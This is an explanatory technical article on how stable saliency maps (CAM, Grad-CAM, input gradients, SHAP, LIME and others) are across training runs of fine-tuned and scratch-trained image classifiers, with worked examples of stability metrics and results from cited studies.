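# Stability and reproducibility of saliency maps in fine-tuned and scratch-trained image models

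## What are saliency maps, and what does it mean to fine-tune a model or train it from scratch?

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of an image by its influence on a classifier's output. The classifier might be a neural network that sorts photographs by the animal in them, or one that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. People who build or check such networks use the maps to see whether the output for an X-ray, for example, depends on the lungs or on something incidental, such as a label in the corner.

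Developers of medical image classifiers usually fine-tune a network, which means they take one that someone else has trained on a large collection of other images and train it further on their own. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) describe this practice as dominant in medical image classification. The alternative is training from scratch, where the network starts from random numbers and learns everything from the target images. Both approaches involve chance, and two networks that classify equally well can yield different saliency maps for the same image. It is not obvious which approach should give more stable maps, because pretrained weights give every training run a common starting point, which ought to make the maps more alike, but also bring in features learned from other kinds of images.

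### From an image to a class score

An image classifier turns pixel values into one number for each class. Researchers designed most saliency methods for convolutional networks, in which small filters slide across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers combine simple patterns into larger ones and produce coarser grids. In Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the last block of a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, outputs 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells for an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels. Each cell lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its value depends on a wider area of the image.

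The layers up to this point form the backbone. The classification head follows and turns the backbone's feature maps into class scores. A common head uses global average pooling, which averages each feature map over its whole grid. The head then computes each class score by multiplying each average by a learned weight for that class, summing the products and adding a constant called the bias. A final function converts the scores into probabilities, but the methods below usually work on the scores before that step.

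### Three ways to draw the map

The oldest of the three maps works on the pixels directly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the observation that a network's score, though highly non-linear, behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels if one stays close enough to a given image. The weights in that sum are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A large derivative means that a small change of the pixel would move the score a lot. With $S_c$ for the score of class $c$ and $I_r(i,j)$ for the value of colour channel $r$ at pixel $(i,j)$, the input-gradient map is

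$$M(i,j) = \max_r \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_r(i,j)} \right|$$

A pixel-level gradient map has the full resolution of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) objected in *Grad-CAM* that such maps look nearly identical for every class, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" highlight the same outlines.

Class activation maps give up resolution and separate the classes better. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took the weights that the head had already learned and applied them to the feature maps before the pooling step. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at grid cell $(u,v)$ and $w_{kc}$ is its weight for class $c$, the class activation map (CAM) is

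$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\, A_k(u,v)$$

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

A CAM needs a head of the pooling kind, and a network without one needs rebuilding and retraining. Grad-CAM removes that restriction. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the learned weights with gradients of the class score, averaged over the $H \times W$ cells of each feature map, and kept only the positive part of the result:

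$$\alpha_{kc} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L_c(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{kc}\, A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

They dropped the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the picture.

Experiments on stability also use five other methods. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*) adds up input gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, often a black image, to the actual image. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) measures how much the output changes when each feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) greys out random sets of image patches and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. *Grad-CAM++*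 (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of gradients with a weighted average of the positive ones. *LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) weights each cell of a feature map by its own positive gradient, whereas Grad-CAM uses one weight for the whole map.

Some saliency methods with different names are nearly equivalent. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the extra weights of Grad-CAM++ on 10,000 images and found nearly all of them close to one half, so the method is roughly the same as Grad-CAM restricted to positive gradients. A few weights, however, had magnitudes above a million, because the formula divides by a quantity that can be close to zero. An erratic map can therefore come from the method's arithmetic, regardless of how the network was trained.

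### Why the class score is the average of its map

For a network with a global-average-pooling head, the CAM and the class score are tied together exactly. Write the score as the head computes it, with $b_c$ for the bias:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

Both sums are finite, so their order does not matter. Summing over the feature maps first gives

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v) = b_c + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v)$$

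The class score is the average of the class activation map plus a constant. (Zhou and colleagues used sums where later networks use averages, and set the bias to zero, so in their version the score is simply the total of the map.)

A 2 by 2 grid illustrates that the mean of the class activation map equals the score when the bias is zero. With the cells listed left to right, top row first, the first feature map is (4, 0, 0, 0) with weight 1, and the second is (0, 0, 0, 2) with weight −0.5. The head averages the feature maps to 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The class activation map is (4, 0, 0, −1), and its mean is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

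Grad-CAM on the same network gives the positive part of the CAM divided by four. The gradient of the score at any cell is the head's weight divided by the number of cells, here 0.25 and −0.125, so the weighted sum is (1, 0, 0, −0.25). Setting the negative value to zero gives the finished map, (1, 0, 0, 0). Rescaling the map for display cancels the division, but the evidence against the class in the bottom right corner is lost, so the map no longer corresponds exactly to the score. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two methods on eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by the number of cells, it matched the CAM to within about 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25. They call the CAM a spatial rearrangement of the evidence already in the score, which limits what an auditor can learn from it.

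The identity fixes the average of the map but not its layout. Suppose a second network produced the same feature maps for every image, but shifted one cell to the right and wrapped round at the edge. Pooling discards position, so both networks would give the same scores. The class activation map in the example would become (0, 4, −1, 0), with its peak in another corner. Training is unlikely to shift a whole grid like this, but the filters in late layers cover large areas of the image, and the score does not require a network to register a feature in the cell that matches its location in the image.

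Sundararajan and colleagues proposed requiring attribution methods to give equal attributions to any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. Otherwise, they argued, a map may depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. The shifted network shows that CAMs violate this requirement, but input gradients and Integrated Gradients meet it because they depend only on the function the network computes.

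### Training from scratch and three forms of transfer

At each training step, the training program passes a small batch of labelled images through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every trainable weight slightly to reduce that error. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Training from scratch starts all the weights at random values and changes all of them.

Transfer begins from a pretrained checkpoint, the saved weights of a network already trained on another dataset. That dataset may be close to the new task or far from it. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared networks trained from scratch on chest X-rays and pet photographs with pretrained ones. One of their checkpoints was trained on more than a million everyday images from ImageNet and another on 224,316 chest radiographs.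 The old head scores the old dataset's classes, so the developer normally replaces it with a new one that has random weights. There are then three usual ways to proceed.

If the backbone is frozen, training changes only the new head. The feature maps for a given image stay the same as in the pretrained checkpoint, so every possible CAM is a weighted sum of the same maps (1,024 of them, for example). Zhou and colleagues made maps this way in 2015. They fitted linear classifiers for scenes, actions and objects to the pooled features of an ImageNet network, and the maps still tended to highlight the regions that distinguish the classes.

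Partial fine-tuning also unfreezes some of the backbone, usually the last layers. The reasoning is that early filters for edges and textures are useful for most tasks, while later ones are more specialised. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, commonly in much smaller steps than training from scratch, so that the network does not quickly lose what it learned before. Cedro and Chlebus used a step size of 0.001 for training from scratch and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning.

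Researchers often use these forms one after another in a single training run. Cedro and Chlebus first trained the head on a frozen backbone and then unfroze all layers. Chapagai and colleagues did the same, with two epochs for the head and twelve for the whole network. "Fine-tuned" in a paper's title can therefore refer to quite different amounts of change to the feature maps, and a comparison with scratch-trained networks is hard to interpret without knowing which form the researchers used.

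### What chance still decides

A run is one complete training, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices. When a model is trained from scratch, the seed determines the initial value of every weight. In fine-tuning, it determines only the initial weights of the new head, a small fraction of the network, because the checkpoint supplies the rest. Initialization is the only source of randomness that clearly differs between the two methods.

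The other sources of randomness remain in both fine-tuning and training from scratch. The program shuffles the training images before each epoch, so their order differs between runs. It also alters the images at random, which is called augmentation. Cedro and Chlebus flipped half of them horizontally and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, and Chapagai and colleagues also varied brightness, contrast, zoom and position. Many networks use dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. With a frozen backbone, data order and augmentation can alter only the weights of the head, while in full fine-tuning they can also alter the feature maps.

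Results can still vary when the seed is fixed, because computers round numbers differently. Chapagai and colleagues report that small arithmetic differences between their training and analysis environments changed 0.18% of the decisions of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

### Five things that "unstable" can mean

Researchers use the word for several properties, and a network can have one without the others.

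Visual noise is scattered, fine-grained variation within a single map, and input-gradient maps are prone to it. Enlarging a CAM from a 10 by 10 grid makes it look smooth whatever the network has learned, so a smooth CAM is weak evidence that the network is stable.

Low repeatability means that the saliency maps for one image differ between training runs of the same network with different seeds. Measuring it requires at least two runs, and preferably many. The comparison between fine-tuned and scratch-trained networks mainly concerns this property.

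Drift is the change in the map for one image between two stages of the same training run. Elangovan and Ting measured drift by comparing networks at epoch 8, with the backbone frozen, and at epoch 19, after they had unfrozen layers. They call the result "explanation stability", but a map can change a lot during training and still finish the same in every run.

Saliency maps can also differ between architectures or between saliency methods, even when training is perfectly repeatable. Chapagai and colleagues scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest and correlated the scores across methods. For their DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME's correlations with those two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. The choice of method can even change which network appears most stable. In Elangovan and Ting's experiment, an InceptionV3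 network drifted least when measured with LayerCAM, but a DenseNet201 drifted least when measured with Grad-CAM++.

Finally, a map can be sensitive to small changes in the image, even when the network and the method are fixed. An example that Sundararajan and colleagues devised for another purpose shows how. It is a "network" with a single input $x$, whose output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. The gradient is 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, so the input-gradient map goes blank between these two points although the output changes by only 0.01.

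Each of the five is a separate matter from whether a map is wrong. Runs can produce the same map because they all rely on the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Two runs can also produce different maps that are both correct, if one network recognises dogs mainly by the head and the other by the body. "Wrong" can mean that the map misrepresents what the network uses, or that the map is accurate but the network uses the wrong thing. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate the two, and they warned against treating an annotated outline as the answer. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, which may well help to identify the species. A prediction can also be wrong when the map is in the right place. In the hospital study by Chapagai and colleagues, the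 DenseNet-121's maps concentrated on the chest about as strongly when the network flagged a disease falsely as when it flagged one correctly.

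## How is the stability of saliency maps measured?

Suppose a developer trains the same network twice with different seeds and draws a saliency map of the same image each time, with the image simplified to a strip of five cells. The maps are A = (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and B = (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1). The first cell has the highest value in both, but the order of the second and third is reversed. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of such differences, and depending on which one they used, this pair would count as anything from identical to mostly different.

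### Signal against noise

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average map with the variation around it. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, computed it over 30 runs. If $M_{r,i}$ is the value that run $r$ gives to pixel $i$, and there are $n$ runs, then

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_r M_{r,i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_r (M_{r,i}-\mu_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

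In the example the average map is (0.9, 0.45, 0.45, 0.1, 0.1), and the top of the fraction is 1.11. Only the second and third cells vary, each by 0.15 around its mean, so the bottom is 0.21 and the SNR is about 5.2. (Dividing by $n-1$ in the variance, as many statistics programs do, would give 3.7.)

An SNR of 1 means that the variation is as large as the average map, but the threshold for a low SNR depends on the kind of map. If signed maps contain only independent noise around zero, the expected SNR is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1 for two runs and 0.19 for thirty. Using few runs therefore makes the maps look more repeatable than they are. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so their average cannot cancel to zero. Even if every pixel took an unrelated random value between 0 and 1 in each run, the SNR would be about 1.7 with many runs, and higher with few. This matters when comparing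 the SNR of Grad-CAM with that of signed gradients.

The ratio also reacts to scale. If the second run produced the first run's map with every value doubled, the SNR would be only 3, although both maps would look the same on screen. The ratio doesn't show where the variation lies either, so fine speckle and a hot spot that moves across the image can give the same number. Woerl and colleagues acknowledged this and checked four images with a second measure, structural similarity, which ranked the saliency methods in much the same order.

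### Correlation and structural similarity

Pearson correlation ignores scale. It subtracts each map's mean and asks whether the remaining highs and lows coincide:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)(B_i-\bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)^2}}$$

For the two strips this is 0.39 ÷ 0.48, or 0.81. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the pixels and gives 0.89.

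Pearson and Spearman correlation can differ by much more. Two maps of 100 pixels might agree exactly on the ten bright pixels, while the other ninety are close to zero and fall in an unrelated order in each run. Pearson correlation is then nearly 1, but Spearman correlation is 0.27 on average, because the ninety unimportant pixels account for most of the ranks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used both measures to compare maps from before and after randomising some of the network's weights, and Pearson correlation showed the greater similarity.

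Keeping or dropping the minus signs also has a large effect on measured stability. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's maps with those it produced after they replaced its top layers' weights with random ones. For Integrated Gradients, the Spearman correlation fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs, but stayed high when they took absolute values first. The bright pixels were still in the same places, and only their signs had changed.

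Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. A program slides a small window over both maps and computes, at each position,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,q_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ stands for a map's mean within the window, $v$ for its variance and $q_{AB}$ for the covariance of the two maps. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. If one window covers the whole strip, the two maps have the same mean and variance, and SSIM reduces to the Pearson value of 0.81. On real images the small windows make it sensitive to local patterns that a correlation over the whole map averages away.

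The constants in SSIM need to suit the scale of the maps. A common value of $k_2$ for images scaled to the range 0 to 1 is 0.0009, but raw gradients can be around 0.001, with variances near 0.000001. The constants then outweigh the other terms in the formula, and SSIM is close to 1 for any pair of maps.

*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) set the threshold for "similar enough" at an SSIM score of 0.99, based on earlier work relating SSIM scores to human perception. It used this threshold to detect whether randomising a layer changed a map at all. The same threshold would be a strict standard for repeatability between runs, and the example pair would fall well below it.

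A low SSIM between two runs can reflect a noisy saliency method even when both networks rely on the same regions. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that, for patches with given means and non-negative covariances, uncorrelated noise minimises the expected SSIM. Normalising the maps does not help. They were analysing the test that compares trained and randomised networks, but the argument also applies to comparisons between runs. If the maps from two runs contain exactly the same underlying pattern, and each also contains independent noise as strong as that pattern, the covariance comes from the pattern alone while the variances include the noise. The second factor of SSIM therefore drops to about one half, as does Pearson correlation.

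### Overlap, position and spread

Someone who reads a heatmap usually looks at the bright area, and overlap (IoU) imitates that. It turns each map into a mask of the pixels above a threshold $\tau$ and divides the shared area by the area that either mask covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\{A>\tau\}\cap\{B>\tau\}|}{|\{A>\tau\}\cup\{B>\tau\}|}$$

At a threshold of 0.2, the first three cells remain in both strips, so the IoU is 1. At 0.5, the first and second cells remain in run A and the first and third in run B, so the IoU is 1/3. Both thresholds are valid, so a study that reports only one of them gives an incomplete result.

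The IoU expected by chance also depends on the threshold. Two unrelated masks that each cover a fraction $p$ of a large image have an expected IoU of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.11 at 20% coverage and 0.67 at 80%. A network with diffuse maps can therefore score higher than one with compact maps without being more repeatable. Elangovan and Ting, who used a threshold of 0.2, reported both IoU and Pearson correlation for the same drift measurements. Under both of their saliency methods, correlation ranked the three networks in the opposite order to IoU.

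They added two coarser measures. One is the shift of the centre of mass, divided by the image diagonal so that images of different sizes are comparable:

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{CoM}(A)-\mathrm{CoM}(B)\rVert}{\sqrt{h^2+w^2}}$$

In the example, the centre moves from position 1.95 to 2.10, about 3% of the strip. The measure works well when a single hot spot moves, but it can fail completely when there are several. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), for instance, have the same centre even though they share no bright cells.

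The other measure is the change in entropy, which reflects how widely a map's weight is spread across its pixels. Dividing each value by the map's total gives shares $p_i$, and the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is zero when one pixel has all the weight and largest when all pixels are equal. Both strips have an entropy of 1.88 bits, so the change is zero, as it is whenever the same values are rearranged. Elangovan and Ting subtract the later entropy from the earlier one, so a negative number in their results means the map became more spread out.

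### Noise inside one map

Researchers use total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, to measure how speckled a single map is, which none of the previous measures can do. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) first subtract the map's mean and divide by its mean absolute value, so that large values alone do not raise the score. With this normalisation, strip A scores 2.9 and strip B scores 5.0. B scores higher because it dips and rises again, but total variation cannot distinguish a second peak caused by noise from one caused by a second relevant object. Blurring lowers the score of any map, including a correct one with sharp edges.

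Some of this noise comes from the network's design rather than its training. Many networks shrink their feature maps with filters that move two pixels at a time, so neighbouring pixels are multiplied by different filter weights and the gradient acquires a checkerboard pattern. Herdt and colleagues replaced those steps with smoother ones and trained the replacements to imitate the originals. This reduced total variation and lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. If a fine-tuned network and a scratch-trained network have different designs, a difference in their total variation may come entirely from the design.

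### Telling two runs apart

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, took a different approach. They collected the maps that two variants of a model produced for many images and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to guess which variant each map came from. If it can do no better than a coin toss, the variants are consistent. With $a_{jk}$ for the classifier's accuracy on variants $j$ and $k$, and $\alpha$ for the number of pairs, the consistency score is

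$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(j,k)} 2\,\lvert a_{jk}-0.5\rvert$$

An accuracy of 50% gives a consistency of 1, and an accuracy of 100% gives 0. As a control, Watson and colleagues compared networks with themselves and got exactly 50%. Four networks for handwritten digits that differed only in their seed gave accuracies between 97.3% and 97.9%, or a consistency of about 0.05.

They had also tried comparing the two sets of maps with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and standard significance tests. The Jensen-Shannon divergence requires an estimate of the probability distribution behind the maps, which adds assumptions. The significance tests returned p-values too small for the computer to represent, which is strong evidence that the maps differ but doesn't measure by how much.

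The score has different weaknesses. The classifier receives the maps one at a time, without information about which two belong to the same image. Suppose one run highlights the left half of every odd-numbered image and the right half of every even-numbered one, and another run does the reverse. No image gets the same map twice, but the two collections can contain the same maps overall, which gives a consistency of 1. The score can also be too low. If one run's maps are always very slightly brighter in one corner, the classifier can identify all of them, and the consistency is close to 0 even though no human could tell the maps apart.

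The linear classifier can also overfit. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets of distinct maps perfectly if there are fewer maps than values. Its accuracy is therefore meaningful only on maps that were not used to train it. Watson and colleagues report an average from ten-fold cross-validation, which normally measures accuracy on such held-out maps, but they call it training accuracy. Comparing a network with itself does not reveal overfitting, because no classifier can separate identical maps.

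### Is the map in the right place?

Localisation measures compare a map with a region that people have marked. They test correctness, or at least agreement with the annotation, but do not directly measure repeatability.

Cedro and Chlebus used two measures. One, Relevance Rank Accuracy, takes as many of the map's top-ranked pixels as there are pixels in the marked region and gives the share that fall inside it. If the marked region in the example is the first two cells, run A scores 1 and run B scores 0.5. A random map scores the region's share of the image, so results from different datasets can't be compared directly. In their three datasets, the average region covered 29.7% of a pet photograph, 18.1% of a COVID-19 X-ray and 1.4% of an X-ray with a collapsed lung.

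Their own measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, also uses the negative values, which stand for evidence against the class. It averages two fractions, the share of the positive weight that lies inside the region and the share of the negative weight that lies outside:

$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positive weight inside}}{\text{all positive weight}} + \frac{\text{negative weight outside}}{\text{all negative weight}}\right)$$

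A random signed map scores 0.5. A map without negative values can score at most 0.5, because the second fraction counts as zero. Runs A and B score 0.375 and 0.30. If a map without negative values had its weight scattered at random, it would score half the region's share of the image, roughly 0.15 for the pets and 0.09 for the COVID-19 images. Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline for these maps as 0, which is the score when all the weight lies outside the region. Grad-CAM scores look less impressive against the random baselines than against 0.

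An older test, the Pointing Game, checks only whether the brightest pixel lies in the target object's region. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) shows how this ignores the distribution of weight across the rest of the map. Maps for a zebra and a person both counted as hits, though the first had 61.6% of its weight on the right object and the second 14.7%. A map for a horse counted as a miss with 64.6% of its weight on the horse. The same paper measures "stability" by zooming into an image and correlating the maps from before and after. This tests sensitivity to the input and involves only one trained network.

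### When agreement means little

A high similarity score can result from how the maps are prepared. Most studies rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so one extreme pixel can change the rescaled values of all the others. If the first cell of run A were 4.5 instead of 0.9, rescaling would push its second and third cells below 0.2, and the IoU with run B at that threshold would fall from 1 to 1/3.

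Coarse maps also agree because photographers tend to centre their subjects, so the broad blobs of two unrelated class activation maps often overlap. One remedy is to measure the similarity of maps that should not match and use it as a baseline. *AtomEx* (2026) describes small models that imitate a vision transformer and divide its images into groups of pixels. For pictures of beagles, 73% of the pixels that models from two seeds both marked as evidence lay in matching groups. When the second seed's map came from a different picture, the figure was 29%, so most of the agreement was real. The 73% leaves out the pixels that only one seed's model marked, which is where the two models disagreed most.

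Maps of the same image can also agree because they do not depend on the class. *CASE* (2025) reports tests in which most saliency methods produced maps that did not differ significantly between class labels. Comparing each map with the same run's map for a wrong class would reveal this.

Three other baselines help. An edge filter marks outlines without a network, so its output is perfectly repeatable. Adebayo and colleagues found this output strikingly similar to that of some saliency methods. Two untrained networks with different random weights show how much agreement comes from the architecture and the image alone. For localisation, the average of all the annotated regions can serve as the map for every image. Lungs are in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so this average may score well, and a saliency map that does not beat it adds no information about the individual patient.

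Networks from different runs sometimes predict different classes for the same image, such as cat and dog. The maps for those predictions then show evidence for different classes, so low similarity is unsurprising. Researchers can draw both maps for one fixed class or drop such images. Elangovan and Ting kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three of their networks classified correctly at both stages of training. This leaves the easier images, and maps may well vary more on the hard ones.

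Average scores can stay steady across runs even when the maps disagree. Suppose one run always highlights the left half of the marked region plus some background to the left, and another run does the same on the right. Both have a Relevance Rank Accuracy of 0.5 on every image, so the spread between the runs is zero even though their maps don't overlap. Cedro and Chlebus found small standard deviations across three seeds, which they attribute to stable behaviour in aggregate and to averaging over 200 images per seed. They call three seeds a minimal estimate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) acknowledges that individual maps vary with the seed but finds that correlations computed over a whole dataset hardly change.

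### A fair comparison

To test whether fine-tuning makes maps less repeatable, a researcher would train several networks from a pretrained checkpoint and several from random weights, measure how similar the maps are within each group, and compare the two groups. The groups should share an architecture, since resolution, checkerboard noise and typical map size all depend on it. They should also share the target data, augmentation, saliency method, layer used for the feature maps, rescaling and test images. If the researcher drops misclassified images, an image should stay only if every run in both groups classifies it correctly. Otherwise, the weaker group will be evaluated on an easier selection of images.

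Equal accuracy is the hardest condition to meet, because pretraining usually raises accuracy. On the collapsed-lung X-rays, the ResNet-50 that Cedro and Chlebus trained from scratch reached an AUC of 0.77, and the pretrained one reached 0.87. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one.) They advise caution about the weaker network's maps. A difference in repeatability between fine-tuned and scratch-trained networks could also reflect how well each group learned the task. Giving the scratch-trained networks more images would close the gap, but the two groups would no longer have equal data. Stopping fine-tuning early would produce networks that nobody would deploy. The best option is a dataset on which both groups reach the same accuracy without these adjustments. If none is available, a researcher can report the comparison both with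 and without matching accuracy.

The number of runs must also be equal, because it strongly affects the SNR, and it must be large enough. Three runs give only three pairs to compare. Ten runs give 45, but these pairs are not independent, since each run appears in nine of them. Adding images does not make up for having too few runs. Cedro and Chlebus based their significance tests on 600 images per group, but these came from three trained networks, so a quirk of one network affects 200 images. A test of the training method should treat the run as its unit of analysis.

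Fine-tuned runs normally all start from one published checkpoint, while each scratch-trained run starts from a new random initialization. The similarity of saliency maps across fine-tuned runs therefore shows only how repeatable fine-tuning is from that checkpoint. Measuring the repeatability of the whole procedure, including pretraining, would require several checkpoints pretrained with different seeds.

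## How much do saliency maps differ between training runs of the same network?

The most detailed measurements for networks trained from scratch come from Woerl and colleagues (2023). They used three convolutional architectures (VGG19, ResNet18 and the much deeper ResNet101) and two ten-class photo datasets, CIFAR10 and Imagenette. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 30 networks from different random initial weights. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their saliency maps differed a great deal.

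### Thirty networks from random weights

For input gradients, the SNR (the size of the average map divided by the variation between runs) was between 0.44 and 0.59. Even at 0.59, the variation is 70% larger than the average map. The table also includes DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an image and a baseline image back through the layers, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

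| Saliency method | SNR for ResNet18 on Imagenette | Range over all six combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.25–0.42 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.44–0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.45–0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.47–0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.58–0.74 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.61–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.61–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.82–3.17 |

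Small differences between the rows mean little, because Woerl and colleagues computed SmoothGrad and LIME on only 50 images and Integrated Gradients on a tenth of the validation set.

An SNR is easier to picture as the resemblance between two runs. If each run's map is a common average plus independent noise, the expected cosine similarity of two maps (a correlation without subtracting the means) is about

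$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

This gives 0.26 for input gradients (SNR 0.59), 0.85 for top-layer Grad-CAM (SNR 2.36) and 0.06 for SHAP (SNR 0.25). In one photograph of a golf ball, the area that a single network's gradients marked barely overlapped with the average map, but Woerl and colleagues had picked that network by hand because it deviated.

Grad-CAM's lead is partly an effect of the measure, because even unrelated random maps can reach an SNR of about 1.7 if they have no negative values. Four of the six top-layer results are below that level, although unrelated maps with only a few bright cells would also score lower. The maps also have little room for fine variation, because a standard ResNet reduces a 128 by 128 image to a 4 by 4 grid at the top layer. Woerl and colleagues still recommend top-layer Grad-CAM to anyone who can train only one network, but they found pairs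 of networks whose top-layer maps of the same dog could lead a reader to different interpretations.

SmoothGrad removes the speckle from a single map, but the smoothed map still depends on the training run. SmoothGrad's SNR stayed below 1 in every combination.

SHAP may still be a good method despite ranking last. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that closely follows the features a network uses will also reveal more of what is peculiar to that network. They also found that the SNR varied between classes but did not correlate with the quality of the predictions, so a confident prediction does not indicate that its map would stay similar after retraining.

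### Where the variation comes from

Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on FashionMNIST, a set of simple pictures of clothing, to find out which properties of a network affect the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of its input gradients. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, training 20 networks for each design. The SNR fell as they added layers and rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters. One would expect this square-root relationship if many parallel paths through the network average out each other's noise.

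Nonlinear steps had the largest effect. The SNR fell sharply when networks included ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Gradients were by far the most repeatable in the simplest networks without these steps, whose training problem is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Watson and colleagues got a matching result with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose training is also convex. Its SHAP maps for handwritten digits had a consistency of 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that a linear classifier cannot tell the runs apart.

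The training recipe seems to matter less than the network's design. Woerl and colleagues repeated the ResNet18 experiment with a slower, more conventional recipe and got an SNR of 0.79, still below 1. Changing the type of normalisation layer raised the SNR only from 0.694 to 0.702.

They also trained ResNet18 networks from the same random initial weights, so that the networks differed only in later random choices, such as which images went into each batch. This raised the average SNR of the input gradients from 0.694 to 0.830, but the regions that the maps highlighted still varied visibly.

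That increase implies a smaller role for the initial weights than it may seem. Let the total variance between runs be 1, and let $x$ be the share that comes from the initial weights. Fixing those weights removes $x$ from the variation. It also adds $x$ to the average map, because all runs now have the same quirks from their common start. Since $0.694^2$ is 0.48 and $0.830^2$ is 0.69,

$$\frac{0.48+x}{1-x} = 0.69, \qquad x \approx 0.12$$

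On this rough estimate, only about an eighth of the variance comes from the initial weights. The estimate assumes that the one set of fixed weights was typical, and the underlying numbers are not very precise, since 0.694 is higher than the 0.56 and 0.59 that ResNet18 scored in the main experiments. Still, starting every run from the same random weights clearly leaves most of the variation in place. A pretrained checkpoint differs from random weights because it already contains useful features.

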